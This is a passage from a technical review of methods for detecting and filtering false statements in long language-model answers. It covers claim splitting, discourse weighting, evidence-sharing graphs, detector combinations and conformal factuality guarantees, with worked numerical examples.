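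Splits that don't preserve truth are easy to find. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, give the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars has a smaller mass and rotates more slowly, but the first fact doesn't explain the second. If a splitter produces only those two claims, the false sentence passes even the strict rule.

To test this on longer texts, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,080 responses that contained flawed links between claims, such as false causes and conditions. Three claim-based checkers, including SAFE and VeriScore, gave these responses average scores of 89 to 93 out of 100. Xie and colleagues' method, which also judges the links, gave them 59.

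The high scores show that the claim-based checkers miss most of the planted errors. The new method's lower score doesn't show that it judges links well, since any stricter method would also give a lower score. When the method identified the type of link correctly, it was 73.7% accurate at judging whether the link was valid. About 78% of the links in the dataset are false, so calling every link false would probably do at least as well.

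Kekatos and colleagues point out that splitting a text can lose what it implies, even when the split preserves truth. For example, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" is literally true if both halves are true, so splitting it in two preserves its truth. But the order of the halves can give the false impression that the fight came before the decision, and neither half contains that order.

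Chan and colleagues show that requiring statements to follow logically from verified facts doesn't solve this either. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true. But most readers would conclude, without any support, that other countries might be affected.

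One proposal is to have a language model list the conclusions readers would probably draw from a statement, and then to check those conclusions too. The statement would lose points for each conclusion the evidence doesn't support. The researchers who proposed this haven't tested it, and they acknowledge that the model might invent irrelevant conclusions.

### How common is this in ordinary answers?

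The best evidence from output that nobody designed to mislead is fairly old. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that only copy sentences, or parts of sentences, from the article. People found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "they" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
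| It is unclear what such a word refers to | 15.4% |
| A false connection between two passages | 1.1% |
| A connection with one side missing | 10.7% |
| Misleading in some other way | 4.9% |

One summary of an article about Mount Everest joined the phrases "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash", which made it seem that the climbers had died cleaning up trash rather than trying to climb the mountain.

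The 30.3% figure probably overstates how often readers would form a false belief. Most of the problems are missing information, as when a summary begins "But they do leave their trash" without saying who "they" are. Wrong references, false connections and other misleading problems occur in at most about 10% of the summaries.

That rate may not apply to current language models, which write their own sentences. A model can replace an unclear "they" with a name, but it can also add a "because" that isn't in the source.

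The newer studies show that checkers can miss these errors, but they give little evidence of how often the errors occur. Zheng and colleagues shuffled events, Liu and colleagues corrupted true claims, and Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o to include flawed links. Xie and colleagues also tested 50 real statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the three claim-based checkers missed the link between claims in 48% to 78% of them. But they had chosen statements that contained such links, and these were political claims rather than chatbot answers.

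Chiang and Lee's biographies are closer to ordinary use, because nobody told the models to merge people, but all the names were ambiguous. If 2% of biography requests involved names like these, and FActScore overrated the results by 16 points, as it did for Llama 2 13B, the model's average over all requests would be only about 0.3 points too high. This would hardly matter for comparing models, but someone who asks about Dick Hanley could still get a biography that merges different people and has a perfect score.

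## Does judging statements together improve on judging them separately?

Judging statements together sometimes gives a more accurate score for the whole response, but the gains are often small and don't hold across datasets. The experiments rarely show that the links between statements caused the improvement. There is clearer evidence that averaging two detectors helps when they make different mistakes.

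### Weighting sentences by their place in the text

A plain mean of the sentence scores weights every sentence equally. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) adjusts the scores using Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a text as a tree. A parser splits the text into phrases, joins them into larger and larger spans, and marks which parts carry the main point and which are supplementary. In "Halvorsen moved to Bergen because the garden had offered her a post", the move is the main point and the offer is supplementary.

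Zhong and Litman parsed 293 summaries of research papers and government reports in which people had labelled the errors. Sentences with errors were, on average, less central to the text. They also conclude that errors are more common in complex sentences, but the difference is small. About 73% of the sentences with errors had a branching structure of their own, compared with 69% of those without.

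The method raises each sentence's score to a power:

adjusted score = s^((1 + m − x) × (1 + h))

Here s is the detector's score, x is how central the sentence is, m is the average of x over the summary, and h is the height of the sentence's own tree (0 for a single phrase). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so raising them to a larger power lowers them.

Suppose two sentences both score 0.80. The first is a single phrase with x 0.1 above average, so its score is raised to the power 0.9 and becomes 0.82. The second has a tree of height 2 and x 0.1 below average, so its score is raised to the power 3.3 and drops to 0.48. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.65. With the same power of 3.3, a score of 0.98 would have dropped only to 0.94, so the method mostly penalizes sentences that the detector already scored lower. The detector still scores each sentence separately.

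The table shows the AUROC for three detectors, first with the plain mean and then with the adjusted scores. DiverSumm has five parts, including the research papers and government reports.

| Detector | Research papers | Government reports | Average of all DiverSumm parts | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.775 → 0.812 | 0.870 → 0.873 | 0.658 → 0.657 | 0.735 → 0.766 |
| MiniCheck | 0.787 → 0.794 | 0.832 → 0.848 | 0.680 → 0.683 | 0.611 → 0.598 |
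| InfUsE | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.844 → 0.847 | 0.608 → 0.626 | 0.634 → 0.663 |

The adjustment improved all three detectors on the research papers and government reports, but the idea for the method came from labelled errors in the same collection of summaries. On the seven other long-document test sets, it improved the result in 9 of 21 comparisons and worsened it in 12, so it may not work well on new kinds of text. Several of these sets are also small (the legal one has 50 summaries).

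Zhong and Litman criticise both the mean and the minimum for ignoring a text's structure, but all three of their baselines use the mean. Their results therefore don't show whether the adjustment beats taking the minimum.

They also tried cutting the source document at the boundaries of its discourse tree instead of at a fixed length, which often changed the results more than the adjustment did. MiniCheck's AUROC rose from 0.787 to 0.852 on research papers, but fell from 0.577 to 0.448 on summaries of several news articles. With both changes, its DiverSumm average was 0.673, slightly below the plain mean's 0.680.

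#### A second test on long summaries

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compares eleven detectors on four sets of long summaries. For each summary, it averages a detector's sentence verdicts and compares that average with two kinds of label. Under the strict label, a summary failed if it contained any error. The other label was the share of the summary's sentences that were correct.

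They recommend the share of correct sentences unless nearly all summaries have very low scores. This avoids the problem that strict labels can leave too few flawless summaries for a reliable ranking. In LongEval, one of the four sets, the reported AUROCs are consistent with only 5 of the 80 summaries being flawless. On two of the other sets, the two labels ranked the detectors almost identically. However, the share of correct sentences favours averaging, as Bouchard and colleagues' label did.

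The adjusted scores did worse on UniSumEval, the set with the newest summaries. The correlation between the BeSpoke detector's scores and the share of correct sentences fell from 0.41 to 0.32 with the adjustment, and to 0.17 when the source was also cut along its tree.

On DiverSumm, the same two changes raised BeSpoke's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 on research papers but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.77 on government reports. Pooling the two kinds of document gives a much larger gain, from 0.62 to 0.90, most of which must come from ranking one kind against the other. A detector can improve this ranking without getting better at finding errors, if one kind has more flawless summaries and happens to get higher scores.

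### Sharing evidence between claims

Claims can also affect one another through the evidence. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) treats every claim and every retrieved passage as a variable that is either true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage from a trusted source starts with 0.99. A language model labels pairs as support, contradiction or neither, and gives each label a probability. An algorithm then uses all of these relationships at once to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and a claim passes if its probability is above 0.5. *FactCorrector* (2026), a system for correcting long answers, builds on this method.

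For example, an output might make three claims about Halvorsen, including a false date of 1921 and a claim about mosses. A library catalogue supports the false date because it lists a reprint. A review supports the claim about mosses, but it appeared in 1912, so it also contradicts the date with p = 0.9.

| Claim | Evidence found for it | Probability alone | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
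| Her first book came out in 1921 | Catalogue, p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| The book described mosses | Review, p = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| She died as director of the garden | Obituary, p = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Checked separately, all three claims pass. Checked together, the date fails.

The calculation gives each claim one weight for being true and another for being false. A supporting passage multiplies the true weight by p and the false weight by 0.99(1 − p) + 0.01p. For the catalogue, p is 0.8, so the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.206, and the date's probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.206), or 0.80. A contradicting passage swaps the two formulas. For the review, p is 0.9, so the true weight is multiplied by 0.108 and the false weight by 0.9. Combining both passages gives weights of 0.086 for true and 0.185 for false, a probability of 0.32. Including the review's link to the second claim raises this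 to 0.33.

Passages can also contradict each other. In the paper's own example, a claim has the same support and contradiction as the date, so its probability is 0.32. A third passage that contradicts the second raises the claim's probability to 0.59, and the claim passes again.

Under the formula, every claim linked to a passage makes the passage look less reliable, even if the passage supports the claim. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. If the review supported ten claims at p = 0.9 instead of one, it would lose most of its power to refute the date, whose probability would go back up to 0.76. This could easily happen with a Wikipedia page that covers most of a biography.

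Marinescu and colleagues also propose a new score for the whole response, the average of −P log P over its claims, where P is a claim's probability of being true. They describe 0 as the best score and say that a response scores infinity if all its claims are certainly false. But −P log P approaches 0 as P approaches 0, so that response would score 0, the same as one whose claims are all certainly true.

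#### Where does the improvement come from?

They tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. The first links a claim only to the passages retrieved for it, the second links every claim to every passage, and the third also links passages to each other. The table shows the average error in a biography's factual precision, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Method | Wikipedia evidence | Google evidence |
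|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| VeriScore | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, a claim's own passages | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, all passages | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, all passages and links between them | 0.11 | 0.16 |

When the passages came from Wikipedia, sharing them across claims cut the error in half. When they came from Google, sharing them increased the error, and the version that kept each claim's evidence separate did best. The two other judge models showed the same reversal. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the Google passages were noisier and led to false matches. The shared version estimated that 77% of claims had support, when the real figure was 62%.

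Even the Wikipedia result doesn't show that calculating the probabilities jointly helps. FActScore checked each claim against only the passages retrieved for it, so the shared version also had more evidence. The paper doesn't test FActScore with all the passages, which would have separated the two effects. Linking the passages to each other didn't improve the results further, mainly because most passages agreed.

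### Passing information between facts

HRKG-HD, the detector that Li and colleagues built alongside the LHD benchmark, links the facts within a response. It works in six steps:

1. A language model writes five more responses to the same prompt.
2. Another model extracts facts from all six responses, with details such as dates and places.
3. A program builds a graph for each response. Each fact is a node with links to its people, objects and details, so two facts about the same book are connected through the book.
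4. Each node has a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Over several rounds, each node mixes its neighbours' numbers into its own, a process called message passing. A fact's numbers then also depend on facts several links away.
5. The program matches facts in the original response with facts in the other five and measures how well they agree. If a fact has no match, a language model checks it separately.
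6. A sentence fails if its facts score too low, and the strict rule turns the sentence verdicts into one for the passage.

The links therefore change the scores of facts but not the way those scores become a verdict.

HRKG-HD was more accurate than the seven other methods on LHD, though a constant verdict would have beaten them all. Li and colleagues attribute its lead to errors that depend on distant facts. They grouped errors by how many links separate a false fact from the facts needed to check it:

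| Distance | HRKG-HD | Simpler fact graphs | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more links | 79.4% | 69.4% | 57.2% |
| 1 or 2 links | 69.0% | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| No dependence on other facts | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

These accuracy figures fit the explanation, but the distances are measured on the kind of graph HRKG-HD uses, which may favour that method. The explanation also fits poorly with results on other benchmarks. Distant errors make up 60% of the errors in LHD but only 17% in PHD, so under this explanation HRKG-HD's lead over the simpler graphs should be much smaller on PHD. But its sentence-level lead is 6.0 points on both, and it is 9.7 points on the GPT-3 biographies, where 19% of errors are distant.

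Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the dates, places and other details, accuracy on LHD passages fell from 68.0% to 58.7%. Replacing the message-passing network with one that ignores the type of link lowered accuracy to 50.0%, the largest drop. This drop is surprising because the original network is untrained and so hasn't learned which links matter.

The replacement still passes messages, so the experiment doesn't show how well HRKG-HD would do if it judged each fact separately. Sawczyn and colleagues' FactSelfCheck would have been a useful comparison because it extracts similar facts and scores each one separately, but it wasn't among the seven.

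The evidence is clearer for judging neighbouring tokens together. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.840 for a network that reads the tokens as a sequence, 11 points higher than for classifiers that judge each token independently. This makes sense because a false phrase usually spans several tokens. Judging neighbouring claims together probably helps less, since Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between errors in neighbouring claims.

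### Combining detectors that work at different levels

Another approach is to run two detectors separately and combine their scores. An early example is *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023), which checks whole sentences and then the names and other entities within them. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, using both levels raised F1 by 0.017 to 0.031 over the better single level on three test sets. Checking only sentences was better than checking only entities on two of the three.

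*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes a score with equal weights for three parts:

- how little the whole response resembles the closest source document
- how poorly the sources support the response's weakest sentence
- the share of words with no close match in the sources

The second part is the strict rule, but adding the other two weakens it. If each part runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of one third, a completely unsupported sentence adds at most one third to the risk score through the second part. An otherwise faithful response with one isolated error could therefore still get a fairly low score.

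*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives results for each part separately. It combines LettuceDetect, which looks for unsupported tokens, with a probe that reads the internal activations of a second language model as that model processes the response. Both produce a score for the whole response:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 0.864 | 0.101 |
| Probe | 0.894 | 0.073 |
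| Both combined | 0.924 | 0.037 |

The combination outperformed the token detector by 0.060 (confidence interval 0.050 to 0.070), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The probe helped most where the token detector was weakest. On summaries, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.746 for the token detector.

This is good evidence for combining detectors, but it doesn't show that they need to work at different levels. The paper attributes the better calibration to averaging scores that err in different directions, so two token detectors with different weaknesses might produce a similar gain.

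### How much more does it cost?

Discourse weighting is cheap. The parser processes the whole DiverSumm test set in a few minutes, and the adjustment itself is simple arithmetic.

FactReasoner can be very expensive because the number of pairs grows quickly. The biographies in its experiment had 31 claims on average, with up to three Wikipedia passages per claim. If no passage appears twice, the number of model calls needed to check one biography is:

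| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One prompt per claim, as in FActScore | 31 |
| FactReasoner, a claim's own passages | 93 |
| FactReasoner, all passages | 2,883 |
| FactReasoner, all passages and links between them | about 11,500 |

Removing duplicate passages lowers the last two numbers, but the third version still costs far more than the second and was no more accurate in the error table above.

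For detectors based on repeated samples, checking statements separately also takes less computation. Bouchard and colleagues' simplest claim detector uses a small model to compare each claim with each extra response, so 31 claims and five extra responses require 155 comparisons. HRKG-HD also needs five extra responses, but it uses a large model to extract and validate the facts in all six texts, then check any unmatched facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical for large or time-sensitive uses.

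The combination in *Grounding Probes* adds much less work. With a small second model, Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's part took about 60 milliseconds, and the combined AUROC was still 0.915.

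## Can a whole answer be guaranteed free of false statements?

A statistical method can guarantee how often answers will be free of false statements, but nobody can guarantee this for a particular answer. Given a target of 80%, the method deletes doubtful statements from each answer so that, on average, at least 80% of the shortened answers contain no false statements. It usually deletes many true statements too, and the guarantee holds only for answers similar to ones that people have already labelled.

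### How the filter sets its threshold

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted their method, *conformal factuality*, from conformal prediction, an older technique that guarantees an error rate for any model's output. Bouchard and colleagues also deleted low-scoring claims, but without a guarantee for what remained.

The user chooses α, the acceptable share of responses with a false claim, and collects n *calibration responses* in which people have labelled every claim as true or false. The method then has four steps:

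1. A detector scores every claim in the calibration responses.
2. For each calibration response, a program finds the lowest threshold at which all the claims scoring above it are true. This is the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has no false claims.
3. The program sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
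4. In each new response, the program deletes every claim that doesn't score above this threshold. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose there are nine calibration responses, α is 0.2, and the nine thresholds are

0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.88

Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth threshold is 0.71. Suppose the same detector gives the claims in the Halvorsen biography these scores: botanist 0.95, directorship 0.85, birth year 0.80, subject of the book 0.70, false publication date 0.40, and Copenhagen 0.30. The filtered biography would be:

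> Ines Halvorsen was a botanist. She was born in 1884. She died as director of the botanical garden in Bergen.

Everything left is true, but the filter has deleted two true statements along with the false date.

With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.88 and the filter keeps only "botanist". With α = 0.05, k is 10, but there is no tenth threshold, so the filter must delete everything. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration responses, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

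### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes the calibration responses and the new response are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This is true, for example, if they are all random draws from the same source.

The new response also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown because the response's claims haven't been labelled. In the example, this makes ten thresholds. If there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. A false claim survives only if the new response's threshold is higher than the eighth calibration threshold, which puts it in rank 9 or 10. The chance of that is 20%, so the filtered response has an 80% chance of containing no false claims.

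For n calibration responses, this probability is k / (n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ probability of no false claims < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit is the guarantee. The upper limit shows that the filter is hardly more cautious than the user asked for.

The guarantee applies to the strict rule without assuming that errors are independent. Each calibration response contributes a single number, which depends only on its most convincing false claim. If errors cluster, or if longer responses give the detector more chances to miss one, the calibration thresholds already reflect this. However, new responses have to be similar to the calibration responses. A threshold calibrated on short biographies would probably be too low for fifty-page reports.

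The method limits how often a false claim survives, but not how many true claims it deletes. The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but the filter then has to delete more claims.

### What the filter deletes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. For each claim, their best detector counted how many of five extra responses contained it.

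About 25% of the biographies contained no false claims before filtering. The filter raised this to about 80% by deleting about half of the claims. On questions from Google users, it raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points and deleted a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting a tenth of the claims.

A guarantee alone doesn't make the output useful. Returning an empty answer to a random 73% of the biography prompts would also raise the share of answers without false claims from 25% to 80%. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did much better, since most biographies kept about half of their claims.

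Even so, the deletions can change what an answer tells the reader. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

A filter can also create a false impression by deleting a claim, and the guarantee doesn't cover such omissions. If the Halvorsen biography also mentioned that she had been director for only three weeks, and that claim scored 0.60, the filter would delete it but keep the claim that she was director.

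### What the guarantee depends on

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over prompts. For one particular set of nine responses, the real rate would typically be about 12 points above or below 80%. With 999 responses, it would be about 1 point off. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on a random half of their data and tested on the other half, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of this variation came from the small test sets.

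If the people labelling the calibration responses miss a false claim, the threshold for that response may be too low. The specialists in the DeepFact study missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. With labels like theirs, an 80% guarantee would mean only that 80% of responses contain no error such a specialist would notice.

**The rewriting.** The proof assumes that the language model that joins the remaining claims doesn't add or remove any.

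### Guarantees for each topic

A filter that averages 80% could still perform very differently across topics, with 95% on famous people and 65% on obscure ones if the prompts were evenly split. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out that no method can give an exact guarantee for every prompt without strong assumptions about the data. They instead offer guarantees for groups of prompts, such as all questions on one medical topic.

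The simplest way to do this is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Cherian and colleagues' method fits the threshold as a function of the prompt's features, so groups can overlap. They tested it on GPT-3.5 biographies, grouping people by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. Their method kept the error rate close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. However, this test allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the detector was too weak to usefully guarantee zero false claims.

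Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed percentage vary from prompt to prompt. In their example, GPT-3.5 answers a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The original filter deletes nearly the whole answer to reach 90%. Their version keeps almost all of it, but guarantees only 63%. They aim to keep at least 70% of the claims for each prompt and set the percentage accordingly, then calibrate the percentages to match the actual rates. On medical questions, the stated percentages ranged from 50% to 85%.

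This arguably gives the reader more information than an empty answer does. But 63% is little reassurance for medical advice, since more than one in three answers with that figure would contain a false claim. "False" is also used loosely here, because GPT-3.5 labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of them written by a language model.

A better detector keeps more claims without weakening the guarantee. With the guarantee fixed at 90%, a learned combination of four detectors kept 39% of the claims in the medical answers, compared with 24% for the count of repeated samples.

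#### A threshold that adapts to the prompt

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adjust the threshold without predefined groups. They split the labelled responses into two sets and train a small network on the first to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt. They then divide the scores by this prediction and calibrate as usual on the second set. The overall guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are poor, because calibrating on the second set corrects for their errors on average.

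They tested eight categories of prompts with 300 responses each. The table shows how often filtered responses by Gemma 3 12B had no false claims when the target was 80%:

| Category | One threshold for all | Adaptive threshold | Separate threshold for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Films | 88% | 80% | 80% |

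Across all eight categories, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points with a single threshold to 0.9 with the adaptive one. Separate thresholds did slightly better, at 0.5, but they require knowing each prompt's category.

The adaptive method makes the guarantee fairer across topics but doesn't make the answers much more complete. Both the single threshold and the adaptive one deleted about 81% of Gemma's correct claims, leaving fewer than five claims in the average response.

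### Keeping reasoning steps with their premises

Deleting claims one at a time can also leave a text that doesn't make sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a maths problem about points on a line. GPT-4 calculates the slope in two ways, then continues with "Setting these equal gives". The ordinary filter deletes the second slope but keeps the next step, so "these" refers to two slopes when only one is left.

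Rubin-Toles and colleagues require *coherent factuality*, which means that every step must follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. At each possible threshold, the filter deletes the low-scoring steps and then any step that has lost one of its premises. Calibration works as before, except that a response counts as correct only if its remaining steps form a valid argument.

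A simpler method is to run the ordinary filter and then delete the stranded steps. This also produces coherent text, but it often overshoots the target and so deletes more than necessary. Calibrating on the graphs avoids this. With the graphs, 90% of the filtered maths solutions were coherent and correct, and the filter kept close to 80% of the steps.

A solution can pass this test without answering the question. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

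A model can also start a second attempt from a filtered solution. GPT got 28% of the problems wrong at first. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the coherent solutions filtered at the 95% level and asked it to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell to 10%. With solutions from the ordinary filter, it fell only to 26%. The guarantee doesn't cover these completed solutions, though, because they contain new claims.

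The graphs are less useful for other kinds of text. GPT-4o produced nonsensical graphs for biographies, some with circular dependencies between claims, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. It also performed poorly on longer solutions. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses the same kind of graph for scientific text, where claims are more likely to build on each other.

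#### Training the detector

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) train a detector to keep as many true steps as possible after calibration. Ordinary training doesn't work with the filter's yes-or-no decisions, so they use gradual ones during training. They then put the trained detector into the original filter, so the guarantee still holds.

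On 202 maths problems with a 97% target, the trained version kept an average of 1.76 steps per problem, 141% more than the untrained version's 0.73 but only a small part of the average 7.3-step solution. It also fell slightly short of the target. With targets of 98% and 99%, it deleted every step of every solution, even though 81% of the solutions were entirely correct. Hittesdorf and colleagues explain that there were too few flawed solutions to estimate such a strict threshold reliably.

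One of their examples shows how counting repeated samples can lead a filter to delete correct steps. A correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, a less common technique that rarely appeared in the model's extra responses. The untrained filter deleted all 12 steps. The trained one kept nine because it also used other evidence, such as a step's place in the argument.

### What happens when the data change?

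In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that answer from retrieved documents. They supplied relevant reference texts, so poor retrieval couldn't have caused the failures.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues calibrated on the GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto, then filtered answers from a different model, Qwen3 4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on maths problems. Some entailment-based detectors still met the target, but only by deleting far more true claims, and they didn't do so consistently with other models. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on answers from the model they were testing, the results were closer to the target.

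In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply as they replaced more claims. This is a harsh test, because it deliberately breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Even if the detector were just as good at spotting the new errors, an answer with more false claims would be more likely to keep at least one.

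Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When the calibration answers contained too few false claims, the results stayed well below the target. A developer would have to know in advance how error-prone the new answers will be.

Chen and colleagues also criticise the usual measure of success, because it counts an empty answer as correct. They suggest reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, and the share that still contain enough information to answer the question. Larger models weren't consistently better at scoring claims. A small entailment model generally matched or beat the language models, and used less than a hundredth of the computing power that one of them did.

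### Limiting false alarms instead

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and limits how often a checker flags an error-free response. Statisticians can run many tests at once while controlling the overall rate of false alarms, and it would be natural to treat each claim in a response as one test.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine four detector scores for a single prompt, rather than scores for many claims, and test the method on short question answering. All four detectors measure agreement among repeated samples.

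The method turns each score into a *p-value*, which measures how unusual the score would be for a prompt that the model answers correctly:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

Here a higher score means an error is more likely, and the model answered all the calibration prompts correctly. The method sorts the four p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with its own limit. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, and ignoring a small safety margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its limit. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.15 and 0.30, the first is above its limit of 0.012, but the second is below its limit of 0.024, so the method flags the prompt.

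At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 82% to 91% of the prompts likely to produce errors on one set of questions and 57% to 71% on the other, depending on the model. It beat all four detectors in only three of eight settings but was never the worst. A detector based on word overlap caught 30% to 73%. These results don't test the guarantee, because the researchers adjusted the limits by hand to get that false-alarm rate.

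The same procedure could be used on the claims of a long response, but it isn't well suited to finding a single error. With 25 claims and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the lowest p-value would have to be about 0.0005 or less. Dividing 5% by 25 instead gives a limit of 0.002 for every claim, which is easier to meet. The first procedure can catch a response that this simpler one misses only if at least four claims look suspicious. Neither procedure guarantees that a passing response is free of false claims.

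### Guaranteeing a low share of false claims

For long responses, limiting the share of false claims may be more realistic than ruling them out. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a relaxed guarantee that, with a chosen probability, at least a given share of the remaining claims are true. They found that relaxing the guarantee brought only small gains.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the average share of false claims among those the filter keeps, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. This is difficult because a stricter threshold can increase the share. For example, if a response has two true claims and one false one, and a stricter threshold removes one of the true claims, the false share rises from a third to a half.

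Standard methods assume that a stricter threshold never increases the error. Prinster and colleagues instead start from the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step, only while the estimated error stays within the limit. On medical questions, their method kept the error closer to the chosen limit than existing methods did and retained more of the true claims. But the guarantee applies to the averaging rule, so a 5% limit still allows an average of five false claims per 100-claim response.
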